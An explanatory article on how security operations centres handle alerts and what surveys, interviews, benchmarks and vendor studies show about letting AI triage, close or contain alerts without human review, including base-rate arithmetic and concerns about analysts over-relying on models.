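# How cybersecurity professionals study what AI can detect and what it may decide

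## What happens to a security alert, and who decides what?

A security operations center (SOC) is the team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks, investigates signs of attack and responds to them. Most of its work starts from alerts, which are notices from detection tools that some recorded activity may be an attack. A large organisation can receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, nearly all of them harmless. Software has helped analysts sort alerts for decades. Language models can now also investigate alerts by searching logs and assessing what they find, and some security teams let them settle alerts without human involvement.

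Whether it is wise to let AI "handle" a security alert depends on the decision, and the word "handle" tends to blur four decisions together. A tool *flags* activity when it raises an alert about it. An analyst or a machine then does a first examination, called *triage*, and either *closes* the alert by marking it harmless or *escalates* it by passing it to a person for deeper investigation. *Containment* limits a suspected attack, for example by isolating a computer or locking an account.

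### The path of one alert

There are thousands of security operations centres (SOCs) worldwide, and no two are organised in quite the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from MITRE, an American non-profit research company. But the main stages of handling an alert recur, and a single login can illustrate them.

Suppose an accountant in Manchester has only ever worked from Britain, and at 2:10 one morning someone logs in to her email from Brazil with the correct password. The email service writes a log entry with the time, account, network address and result. The entry only records the login, and a separate detection rule flags it as suspicious. Microsoft's cloud-monitoring product has a ready-made rule for "activity from infrequent country", which stores the places each user has worked from and raises an alert when activity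 comes from a place that user has never visited or hasn't visited recently. *Activity from Infrequent Country* (Songer, 2021), a public rule for passing these alerts to other monitoring systems, instead describes a place new to every user in the organisation. Under that definition, the accountant's login would not have raised an alert if a colleague had worked from São Paulo the month before. The signal is weak under either definition, and Microsoft lists it among detections that may not deserve an alert but still give useful context.

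The alert then goes to the SIEM (security information and event management), the system that collects logs from many sources and lets analysts search them. It also receives alerts from endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches individual computers. Many SOCs also run a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which carries out prewritten responses. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe three tiers of analysts. Tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate what tier 1 sends them, and tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders and do forensic work.

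A tier 1 analyst opens the accountant's alert and checks whether she is travelling, whether she confirmed the login on her phone, whether the same address has appeared in other alerts, and what the account did next. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, watched five analysts at a commercial SOC think aloud through 400 such investigations. The researchers had planted ten attacks among the real alerts because genuine attacks were too rare to wait for. Investigations took a median of four actions, but alerts from the planted attacks took eight. In 97% of investigations, analysts checked how the affected machine had behaved, but they looked at related alerts in only about half. Sometimes one clue was enough to dismiss an alert, and in 24 investigations the analyst cited a "404" reply, meaning that the requested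 page did not exist, as a direct reason for doing so.

The accountant's alert can now go three ways. If her calendar shows a holiday in Rio and her phone confirms the login, the analyst closes it. If the evidence is unclear, the analyst escalates it to tier 2. If her account has just begun to forward invoices to an outside address, somebody should lock the account at once, but that person may not work in the SOC. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed staff of several firms that monitor other companies' networks for a fee. One lead analyst explained that the firm could only watch and notify, and that the customer kept the power to cut off a connection.

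### Which decisions are final

An alert still needs a decision while it is in the queue and after an analyst escalates it. A mistake at either point mainly wastes someone's time, although analysts can miss a real attack if the queue is long enough.

Containment takes effect immediately and can also do damage. In Microsoft's example, a senior executive on a tropical island needs to approve a large last-minute order, but the unusual-country block has shut them out of the ordering system. This kind of error gets noticed because the executive will complain. An administrator can then restore access, though the order may already be lost.

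Closing an alert is in practice a final decision, although it looks like the mildest of the four acts because the software usually lets an analyst reopen the alert. Nobody complains about a wrong closure, and once the alert has left the queue, nobody has a reason to reopen it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review, so a real attack behind it goes on undetected. One mistake can also close several alerts. Microsoft's system groups related alerts into an incident, and resolving the incident resolves every active alert in it. SOCs commonly leave closing to their most junior staff. The five analysts whom Kersten and colleagues observed were interns with about three months' experience.

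The 2013 break-in at the American retailer Target shows that detecting an attack doesn't guarantee a response. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new detection tool flagged the attackers' malware, and the company's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues write that most SOCs likewise avoid automatic decisions that could disrupt the business, because their tools raise so many false alarms.

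### False positives and benign triggers

A false positive is an alert or verdict that treats harmless activity as an attack. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC staff, and 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives. In follow-up interviews with 21 people from seven SOCs, a lead analyst said that 99% of all alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at every one.

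When the researchers asked what "false positive" meant, they learned that many of these alarms were accurate. An incident responder called them "benign triggers", meaning that the rule detects the condition it was written to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation. For example, rules that look for outdated and vulnerable versions of Java go off all day at companies that knowingly keep old versions running. A false alarm in the strict sense comes from a bad rule. One customer sold a piece of furniture that its system described as a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database.

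A better-written rule can fix the furniture problem, but it won't prevent the alert about the accountant's holiday, because the login really did come from an unusual country. To close that alert correctly, an analyst or an AI needs a fact about the organisation that isn't in the alert and that the SOC may not have. One team, for example, investigated a large amount of odd network traffic before learning that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

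The two meanings may also explain a disagreement in the research. In *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed SOC staff who did not regard false positives as a serious problem, which surprised other researchers. People who use the term only for alerts from faulty rules could well say this while handling many benign triggers. Neither study can show how common each kind is. Alahmadi and colleagues recruited participants through their own contacts, mostly in the security industry, and do not claim statistical significance.

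### How many alerts, how few attacks

In the survey by Alahmadi and colleagues, 45% of respondents reported receiving fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, while some at large enterprises reported more than 100,000, with fewer than 20 analysts to look at them. One participant estimated that one in a hundred alerts was real, while another estimated a quarter.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, uses actual alert records rather than estimates. The SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois, gave the researchers 115.6 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, along with its forensic reports on successful attacks. The SOC's nine-person team received about 135,000 alerts a day in the first part of that period and about 25,000 a day in the second. The researchers investigated the causes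 of the 14.4 million alerts from the second part with help from SOC analysts. At least 49% were benign triggers. Another 27% came from failed attack attempts, nearly all of them scans for weak points, and the researchers could not explain 24%. Only 1,114 alerts, about 0.01%, came from successful attacks.

Even 0.01% makes attacks look more common than they were. According to the study's list of incidents, the 1,114 alerts came from three attacks, one of which set off 1,101 of them. Three attacks in 578 days of data is one for every 4.8 million alerts. The definition of an attack matters just as much, because counting failed attempts would raise the share of real attacks above a quarter. The SOC that Kersten and colleagues studied tells its analysts to dismiss failed attempts against internet-facing systems, so an analyst there can correctly close an alert about someone who really was trying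 to break in.

The attack with 1,101 alerts happened in November 2021. At 3:42 in the morning, an intruder got into a server through a database account that had no password, without triggering an alert. Two minutes later the server began to scan hundreds of outside machines, which triggered the first alert. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, almost three and a half hours after that alert. Yang and colleagues note that the SOC might have had trouble detecting the attack if the intruder had stayed quiet after getting in. Over the full four years, the center suffered eleven successful attacks. Four of them were discovered without network alerts, through account owners or other outside reports and tools, so better triage would not have helped with those.

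The data come from one SOC with an unusually open network, and they leave out alerts from software on individual computers. The unexplained quarter may also include attacks that nobody found. But successful attacks are so rare that none of these limitations changes the problem their rarity creates.

### The base-rate problem

The base rate is the share of all alerts that come from real attacks. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) shows why even very good detectors fail when the base rate is low. Axelsson starts with a medical example. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that the false positives far outnumber the true ones. People tend to guess much higher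 because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

For a detector, write *I* for an intrusion and *A* for an alarm. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) ÷ [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(not I) × P(A|not I)]

Axelsson imagined a small office network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one in 100,000 harmless events, about a third of its alarms would still be false. At one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, 98% would be false, and Axelsson thought nobody would care by then when the alarm went off. The false-alarm rate limits the share of alarms that can be real, and improving the detection rate barely raises that share.

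The same arithmetic applies to triage. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, one of them from a real attack, and its triage system flags 99% of real attacks and 1% of harmless alerts. On an average day, the system passes on 0.99 real attacks and about 100 harmless alerts, so analysts examine roughly 100 false alarms for each attack found. That is still far less work than examining all 10,000 alerts.

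A system that closes every alert is right about 9,999 out of 10,000, which makes it 99.99% accurate, but it never finds an attack. The useful system is only 99.0% accurate. The table compares both with a third system, which raises the same false alarms as the useful one and misses half of all attacks. A "suspected" alert here is one that the system classifies as an attack and sends to a person. The system closes all the others.

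| Measure | Definition | Finds 99% of attacks | Finds half of attacks | Closes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Real attacks suspected, out of all real attacks | 99% | 50% | 0% |
| Miss rate | Real attacks closed, out of all real attacks | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | Harmless alerts suspected, out of all harmless alerts | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Precision | Real attacks, out of all suspected alerts | 1.0% | 0.5% | undefined |
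| Reliability of closures (negative predictive value) | Harmless alerts, out of all closed alerts | 99.9999% | 99.995% | 99.99% |
| Share sent to people | Suspected alerts, out of all alerts | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Accuracy | Correct verdicts, out of all alerts | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.99% |
| Attacks missed in a year | | about 4 | about 180 | 365 |

The reliability of closures deserves particular suspicion because it seems like the right measure for deciding whether to let a machine close alerts, yet it barely differs between a system that misses four attacks a year and one that misses 180. Axelsson noticed this too, and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse. When attacks are rare enough, the absence of an alarm is nearly always right, whatever the quality of the detector. This did not concern him, but it can mislead anyone judging automated closure. A vendor could truthfully advertise that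 99.99% of its closures are correct while selling the system in the last column.

The agreement rate, which is how often an AI's verdict matches a human analyst's, has a similar weakness. If both close nearly every alert, they will nearly always agree, including on the attacks they both miss. Recall and the miss rate are more informative because they exclude harmless alerts. Tsegai and colleagues report that five common designs of AI agent each missed at least 40% of attack-related alerts, and closing many harmless alerts would not lower that figure. But recall in triage usually counts only attacks that raised an alert, and at the supercomputing center four out of eleven attacks raised none on the network.

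People also use "false-positive rate" for two different quantities. The analyst's 99% was the share of alarms that were false, which is one minus precision. The false-alarm rate in the table is the share of harmless alerts that were wrongly flagged. In the worked example, the same system scores 99% on the first measure and 1% on the second.

Rarity also affects human judgement. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, so he relied on studies of industrial plants, where operators lose trust in a device well before half of its alarms are false. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews some later experiments. In one, people who had trained on a set of alarms of which 52% were real later found more attacks, and raised fewer false alarms, than people who had trained on a set with 12%. In another, people became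 worse at spotting malicious emails as the emails became rarer. Even 12% is about a thousand times the share that Yang and colleagues measured, so a human analyst's judgements on a real queue cannot safely be assumed correct.

### Machines that already decide alone

Automatic decisions are much older than language models. Antivirus programs quarantine files and spam filters divert mail without asking anyone. SOAR platforms extended the practice to containment. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that staff write a "playbook" for responding to a given event, and the platform then quarantines a machine, blocks traffic or revokes a user's credentials when that event occurs. The guidance warns that a badly configured platform can mistake normal behaviour for an attack and interrupt services, and it advises organisations without an experienced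 security team against using SOAR. Even the response to the accountant's alert can be automated. Microsoft explains how to do this for logins from infrequent countries, and gives the stranded executive as its reason.

From late 2020, the supercomputing center's automatic blocking system handled 44.9% of network alerts in real time, mainly by blocking the outside address involved, and left about 13,800 a day. Its designers meant it to be conservative and to act only on patterns they trusted. Yet according to Yang and colleagues' figures, about two in five of the alerts it acted on were benign triggers, including scans by firms working with the center to test its defences. Temporarily blocking an outside address does little harm, so that rate is tolerable, but it would be too high for locking employees out of their accounts.

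In all these cases a person made the decision in advance, by writing a condition and a consequence that colleagues could read and dispute. A playbook that locks every account after a first login from Brazil will lock the accountant's even if she is there on holiday, and anyone can see why. A language model that reads her calendar, login history and recent messages before closing the alert judges her individual case, using steps that nobody wrote down in advance.

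## Are security professionals studying this, and how good is the evidence?

Security professionals and academics are studying how much of the work on alerts AI can do. But they have learned much more about practitioners' opinions, the time AI saves and its benchmark scores than about the quality of its decisions in working SOCs. Employers also measure savings more often than detection. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports a survey of 536 security and IT staff by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation. Asked how their organisations measure whether AI works, 45% named savings in time and cost, and only 25% named recall, the share of real attacks that the AI catches. In the same survey, 41% said they run AI alongside their existing systems. Comparing the two could reveal missed attacks, but outsiders can't learn from the results unless someone publishes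 them.

### What each kind of study can show

Surveys can show how common a practice or an opinion is, but respondents may be wrong about their own tools. Exabeam, a security supplier, commissioned a survey of 1,000 professionals. According to Digitalisation World's *Exabeam research uncovers AI disconnect between security leaders and practitioners*, 71% of executives said AI had made their teams more productive, but only 22% of analysts agreed. Another supplier's survey, Darktrace's *Chapter 3*, also found executives more likely than other staff to believe that AI acts on its own in their SOC. A larger sample couldn't show which group is right, because that would require measuring the work itself.

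Interviews bring out the reasons behind such opinions. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, asking each to draw an ideal workflow using a language model and then argue against it. All 25 had already used language models, so they do not represent the profession, and interviews cannot establish how often an AI is wrong. This research is also young. Thurner and colleagues compare their work with six earlier practitioner studies of AI in SOCs, but four of those did not cover generative AI and the other two each looked at a single organisation.

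Researchers who join a SOC can watch what analysts do. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-month study in which two doctoral students worked as tier 1 analysts in a university's SOC. The team built an AI agent that investigates an alert and drafts a report, and offered it to experienced colleagues, who ran only three tickets through it in the first four weeks. After the researchers added screenshots of the sources the agent consulted, analysts used it on 105 tickets in about nine weeks. The researchers might never have learned from interviews how much the screenshots mattered.

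The analysts kept at least some of the agent's text in 91% of the 108 tickets, and its verdict in 67%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the analysts chose which alerts to give the agent and could read its reasoning before they decided. Sometimes the right answer was unclear. In seven tickets, the agent called an alert malicious but the analyst closed it as benign. Banstola and colleagues found one clear error by the agent and considered the other six judgement calls.

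A randomised trial can show that the AI caused a difference, because chance decides who uses it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 analysts to sort reported emails with or without help from Microsoft's AI agent. To get that control, the trial used an artificial task. Each analyst judged 25 emails from folders of prepared files, and a fifth of the emails were malicious.

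Benchmarks include the correct answer for each case. Tsegai and colleagues replayed four days of recorded activity that included a staged attack, so they knew which of their 1,247 alerts came from the attack and could count every miss. But 18% of those alerts came from the attack, compared with about 0.01% at the supercomputing center, and all but five of the attack alerts came from two kinds of scanning. Comparisons with people can also be weak. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on 794 security cases, compares the agent's results with estimates of how well analysts typically do, not with the results of analysts who worked on the same cases.

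Suppliers' production figures cover real alerts, and more of them than any researcher could stage, but suppliers choose which figures to publish. For example, Rapid7 (2025) advertises a "benign alert closure rate" of 99.93% for its AI triage, which doesn't show how many alerts about real attacks the AI closed.

### A review of 87 studies

To grade the research, Ndichu and colleagues searched for work published from 2015 to 2026 and found 1,842 records, or 1,391 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 284 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 92 by reading full texts. They added another 27, mainly by following citations, for a total of 119. Of these, 87 are core studies that apply AI directly to handling alerts, report numerical results and describe their methods in enough detail to assess. The other 32 are earlier surveys and background works.

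The review sorts the core studies by the stage of work the AI performs. *Filtering* removes probable false alarms before an analyst sees them, and *triage* here mostly means ranking the alerts that remain. *Correlation* links alerts that may belong to the same attack. The last group covers generative AI, which can help at any stage, for instance by summarising an incident.

Ndichu and colleagues also place each study in an evidence tier based on how realistic its setting is. These tiers are unrelated to the tiers of analysts. Tier 1 studies use a real SOC's alerts or a system in operation. Tier 2 studies use public benchmarks or detailed simulations, so even a careful benchmark study is in tier 2. Tier 3 studies have very limited or invented data, or no measurements.

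| Stage | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| Triage | 2 | 19 | 5 | 26 |
| Correlation | 0 | 29 | 1 | 30 |
| Generative AI | 2 | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| All core studies | 9 | 65 | 13 | 87 |

Only nine studies, about one in ten, reach the top tier. Six are peer-reviewed tests of a system. The review considers two others weaker evidence: an earlier Microsoft trial of its own security assistant, with 149 novices, and a preprint on how analysts at one organisation used GPT-4. The ninth, Yang and colleagues' count of alerts at the supercomputing center, did not test an AI.

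Four of the six peer-reviewed tests share authors with the review. Ndichu and colleagues disclose this, had co-authors without a stake grade those studies, and released their data so others can recalculate the results. Without their own studies, the top tier would shrink to five studies, only two of them peer-reviewed tests of a system, and the shortage of realistic evidence would look worse.

The shortage is partly due to organisations rarely sharing their alerts. About two-thirds of the filtering studies use two public collections of network traffic, which contain no alerts or analysts' decisions. The review found no public dataset that fully supports testing how well an AI ranks alerts, and it advises readers to treat published performance figures as upper bounds. It also found very few negative results, which suggests that disappointing systems tend to go unpublished.

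Researchers have seldom tested these systems against attackers who adapt to them, and even less often tested whether a system that works in one organisation works in another. Of the 87 studies, 79 use a single environment, seven are conceptual or rely on simulation, and only one covers two environments, one of which is a public dataset.

Transfer matters because the same alert can mean different things in different places. A model may learn that one machine is always harmless when that machine is simply the organisation's own security scanner. Banstola and colleagues saw the opposite problem at the university. Their agent could not decide about 15 alerts for a type of network tunnel, which analysts closed because students often set up such tunnels. A bank would have good reason to investigate the same alert.

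### Who does the research, and what they stand to gain

Security vendors carry out much of the research that uses professional analysts or live alerts. Bono, who works for Microsoft, concluded that the trial supported closing emails that Microsoft's product classified as harmless, which the product was already doing. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports a test of a system in Sophos's commercial monitoring service, and two of the three authors worked for Sophos.

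Surveys also have commercial ties. A security supplier sponsored the SANS report. Bromiley's biography in the report lists the author's employer as Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, but the SANS website lists LimaCharlie, another security company. The software company Elastic offers a separate SANS survey, the *2026 SANS SOC Survey*, on its own site, where it highlights that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

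Even claims that a study is independent need checking. Dropzone AI (2025) called a study of 148 participants "independent," but it tested Dropzone's own product, and Dropzone released the study in partnership with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that analysts who used the product were 22–29% more accurate.

None of this shows that the results are wrong. Suppliers have the alerts and the customers, so excluding their research would leave out most of what is known about AI triage at scale. Some also publish unwelcome findings, as Exabeam did. Bromiley reports that 63% of practitioners saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. But a company with a newer product can benefit from publicity about the failings of older ones.

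A commercial interest is more likely to affect what gets measured than to produce false numbers. A company that sells time savings will naturally measure time, and it has little reason to pay for a search through closed alerts for attacks that its product missed. Academics have interests too. Banstola and colleagues built the agent they studied, and Tsegai and colleagues proposed a new design that outperformed competing designs on their own benchmark. In both cases, people who did not build the system should repeat the test on alerts that its makers did not choose.

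### Who has tested AI making the last decision?

Many studies measure how much work AI can remove. *Carbon Filter* (2025), for instance, describes a triage system that thousands of customers use and that cuts false alerts by more than 82%. Such figures don't show whether AI's decisions are right when nobody checks them, and far fewer studies examine that.

The review classes 55 of the 87 core studies as "automation", meaning that the system works without feedback from a person while it runs. Of these, 29 are correlation studies, none of which reached the top tier. Filtering is closer to a final decision than correlation is, because a filter that removes an alert has in effect closed it. Four of the top-tier studies tested filters on real alerts.

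The Cloud Security Alliance study covered escalated alerts that need a human to confirm an attack, according to the scope quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It therefore does not count as a test of final decisions.

At least six studies from 2025 and 2026 test whether an AI could settle an alert, or act on one, without a person's agreement. They vary greatly in size. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) includes a trial in which an agent had to close or escalate just six invented alerts, so its perfect score means very little. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) put four language models through simulated attacks in which they could isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. The table lists all six studies.

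| Study | Decision given to the AI | Test material | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsegai and colleagues | Close or escalate | 1,247 alerts from replayed activity | Missed attacks; share of alerts sent to people |
| *SIR-Bench* | Real attack or false alarm | 794 cases, 475 of them real attacks | Missed attacks; false alarms |
| *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* | Close or escalate | 6 invented alerts | Precision; recall; simulated triage time |
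| Barnes | Containment | 40 simulated attacks per model | Wrong actions; evidence checked before acting |
| Bono | Close emails judged harmless | 93 real emails, some with altered AI verdicts | Precision; recall; malicious emails found per minute |
| Turcotte and colleagues | Close alerts judged harmless | About 3.1 million live alerts | Share of alerts closed; false-negative rate |

In five of the six studies, the AI's decisions had no effect on a real organisation. Even in Bono's study, analysts reviewed every email, and Bono then calculated what would have happened if the agent had closed the ones it judged harmless.

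Only Turcotte and colleagues report on a system that closed alerts in live service. It is a conventional machine-learning model that predicts what analysts would do, rather than a language model that investigates alerts itself. It learns from which alerts Sophos's analysts choose to investigate, and Sophos immediately labels the rest benign. If analysts routinely overlooked some kind of attack, Sophos would label those alerts benign too, and the system would learn to close similar ones. Ndichu and colleagues mention this system but exclude the paper from their 87 core studies because they added it after their search had closed.

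The evidence is thinnest for containment. Of the six studies, only Barnes's covers it, and that study used simulated attacks on a simulated company, so no real employee lost access when a model acted against the wrong target.

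## Which decisions do practitioners trust AI to make unreviewed?

There are few tests of AI's final decisions, so security teams mostly rely on their own experience to decide how far to trust it. Most practitioners want a person to check its verdicts. In the 2026 SANS AI survey, none of six tasks had a majority of respondents confident in AI working unreviewed. In interviews, people who gladly let AI write their reports hesitated to let it judge an alert. Field studies broadly confirm this caution, but they also show analysts filing an AI's findings almost unchanged once they are used to working with it.

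### Confidence by task

SANS put its main survey to 536 security and IT staff and a separate set of questions to 57 senior security leaders. According to Bromiley, all 536 worked for organisations that were introducing AI or planning to, so the results are weak evidence about firms that have rejected it. Only a tenth of the respondents were SOC analysts. The rest included managers, system architects and administrators, some of whom may rarely handle an alert. SANS (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, which both sell AI for security work.

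SANS asked respondents how confident they were in AI's decisions "without human interaction" and let them select any number of tasks. The table's last column compares each task with the decisions involved in handling an alert, although SANS did not define the tasks in those terms.

| Task | Share who ticked it | Decision about an alert that it could include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat classification | 49% | Naming the type of threat, which need not settle the alert |
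| Vulnerability prioritisation | 40% | None, because it ranks weaknesses to repair |
| Alert triage or prioritisation | 37% | Closing or escalating, or only ranking |
| Incident response | 37% | Containment, or only planning a response |
| Confirming a real threat | 30% | Escalating |
| Detecting unusual behaviour | 29% | Flagging |

Bromiley explains the order by saying that AI tends to do well at structured classification and to struggle with judgements that are new or depend on context. The survey's wording may also have affected the order. It is hard to triage an alert without deciding whether the threat is real, yet more people trusted AI with triage than with confirming a threat. Many of them may have taken triage to mean ranking alerts rather than closing them. No option described closing an alert as harmless, so the survey doesn't show how many practitioners would trust AI with that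 decision, which is the one people are least likely to review.

The tick boxes also don't show how confident respondents were. Someone who thinks AI is usually right counts the same as someone who would let it run overnight unsupervised. An empty box could mean that the respondent distrusts AI for that task or has no experience using AI for it. Only 7% chose "none applicable".

Respondents had reasons to doubt AI tools. The 63% who reported significant shortcomings complained mainly of false alarms, trouble recognising new threats, and confident answers that were wrong. When SANS asked respondents how often an AI tool had led their team in the wrong direction in the past 12 months, 32% said never, 23% said one to five times, and 42% said more than five times, including 9% who said more than 20 times.

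These counts are hard to interpret without knowing how often each team used AI. Fifteen bad suggestions would be a good record out of 10,000 but a terrible one out of 30. Respondents could also count only the errors they had discovered. Reported shortcomings rose from 45% in 2025 to 63%, but this doesn't show that AI got worse, because active use of AI in security rose from 50% to 78% over the same year and more people had the chance to see it fail. Dave Shackleford, a SANS instructor who comments on the results in Bromiley's report, interprets the increase this way.

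Teams are better equipped to notice AI's false alarms than its misses. 37% track precision, which reflects false alarms, but only 25% track recall, which reflects misses. About half (49%) check AI's work by examining incidents afterwards, which only helps with attacks that somebody has already discovered. Slightly more (52%) hold periodic reviews, which could uncover missed attacks if reviewers sampled closed alerts, but Bromiley doesn't report what the reviews cover.

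### Why the surveys seem to disagree

Other survey questions produced much lower figures. Among SANS respondents whose organisations use AI, only 7% called their deployment "fully autonomous", meaning the AI operates with very little oversight. Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* reports that 14% of security professionals let AI take remedial action in their SOC with no human in the loop. A few of the remaining 86% were unsure.

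SANS asked for an opinion about a task, and 37% of its sample would trust AI with unreviewed incident response. Darktrace asked what the SOC lets AI do, and only 14% of its sample allow it to act alone. These results are compatible, because an analyst may believe that AI would respond correctly and still work for a company that requires a manager's approval. "Incident response" is also a broader term than remedial action, since it can include collecting evidence and planning next steps, neither of which cuts off anyone's access.

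The 7% comes from a different kind of question, in which SANS asked respondents to rate the maturity of their deployment. "Fully autonomous" was an alternative to "mature production" (27%) and "mission-critical" (11%). A team whose AI closes routine phishing alerts alone but leaves everything else to people could reasonably choose "mature production", so the 7% probably understates how many teams let AI make at least some decisions alone.

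The samples differ as well. According to Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026 Methodology*, 1,540 people in 14 countries answered online in October and November 2025. Most held leadership roles, and only 8% were security operators, analysts or incident responders. In Darktrace's results by role, 18% of executives but only 9% of analysts said that AI could act independently in their SOC. Most analysts (58%) said it could act with human approval, and 27% said it could only make recommendations. A sample with more analysts would probably have produced a headline figure below 14%.

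In the SANS AI survey, half of the leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners who answered an identically worded question. The data cannot support Bromiley's claim that this is a real difference in perception. The two groups may have worked for different organisations, and with only 57 leaders, the leaders' figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points even if the sample were random.

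The gap may not be specific to AI either. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a separate survey of 444 people who work in security monitoring or operations, in which 69 senior leaders answered their own set of questions. Of the leaders, 59% said management paid close attention to hiring and keeping SOC staff, but only 32% of practitioners agreed. Leaders may view whatever they are responsible for more favorably than practitioners do.

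In Crowley's survey, 79% of respondents use AI, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% outside one. "AI" here includes older machine-learning tools, so the 79% doesn't show how many SOCs use language models. Still, the results for generative AI were similar in the AI survey, where 41% of respondents said their organisation used it for security tasks under a strict policy and 39% said it was used informally, with no policy.

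Informal use makes it harder to tell which decisions AI is allowed to make. If no policy exists, each analyst decides how carefully to check the AI's work. An analyst who pastes a log into a chatbot, reads that the activity looks normal and closes the alert has in effect let the AI decide. That analyst could still truthfully tell Darktrace that AI in their SOC only makes recommendations. Crowley thinks an analyst who trusts a tool too readily is a greater risk than a bad tool.

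### What practitioners accept and reject

Interviews give a better idea of which decisions people would leave to AI and why. Thurner and colleagues interviewed their 25 practitioners between January 2025 and April 2026, for 79 minutes on average. Each participant listed possible uses of language models in a SOC and placed them on a grid by likely impact and feasibility. Participants later rated five risks, including invented information, data leaks and excessive reliance on the model. The researchers noted whether each claim came from experience or expectation.

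Participants were most willing to give AI writing and reading tasks. They rated incident reports high for both impact and feasibility, and almost all found language models helpful for summarising news about current threats. One engineer's SOC was still testing AI-written report text when the engineer was interviewed, and later put it into routine use. Another participant gave a model the manual for an unfamiliar wireless controller and asked it to interpret the device's logs.

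They were much less willing to delegate security judgements. About half could imagine a model spotting unusual activity and raising alarms by itself, but they doubted it was feasible. Some objected to the randomness of a model's answers, and others to the cost of processing millions of log entries a day. Most thought current models couldn't analyse incidents. They thought AI could help with triage, for instance by comparing a new alert with old ones, but a majority clearly preferred assistance to automation.

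One SOC manager's model kept flagging the company's backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers that ran at night. Conventional detection rules often raise similar false alarms. About half of the participants blamed such errors on missing context, and some said their SOC had failed to supply the right data. Thurner and colleagues caution that the participants are experts in security rather than in language models, and may misjudge why a model fails.

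Participants disagreed about locking accounts automatically. One analyst thought a delayed response was riskier than an occasional mistake, since an administrator could unlock the account the next day. Another considered automated actions too risky. Each view suits some cases. If an intruder is forwarding invoices from an accountant's mailbox at night, waiting for the day shift could be expensive, while a mistaken lock might interrupt her work for an hour. But if an executive with a large order to approve is locked out by mistake, restoring access the next day could be too late. The analyst who favoured locking worked in a company's own SOC, while the one who opposed it worked for a firm that monitors other organisations, where a mistake would lock out a customer's staff. Two people are too few to show that this difference explains the disagreement.

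Security chiefs in the study tended to see automation as unavoidable because of the number of alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already used a language model to automate the triage of "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when an account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. This is close to the accountant's case. Analysts put more emphasis on checking by hand, but Thurner and colleagues did not design the study to compare roles and warn against reading much into the difference.

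Earlier research on SOCs found analysts worn down by false alarms. In these interviews, the main fear was instead that a model would dismiss a real attack and a person would accept its verdict. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." Excessive reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview. According to one SOC manager, people could see that the model works well, skip one review because that is easier, and keep skipping until the model makes most of the decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few participants admitted that they did not always check AI output.

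Most participants therefore wanted models to err on the side of false alarms. In the earlier example of a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% would send people about 500 harmless alerts a day instead of 100. A model cautious enough to satisfy these participants could bring back some of the overload that led the SOC to adopt it.

Some participants also saw a weakness in human review, saying that only experts can reliably spot a model's mistakes. Yet junior staff do much of the triage, and other participants thought they would benefit most from AI. The model's explanations may not solve this, because they can be persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

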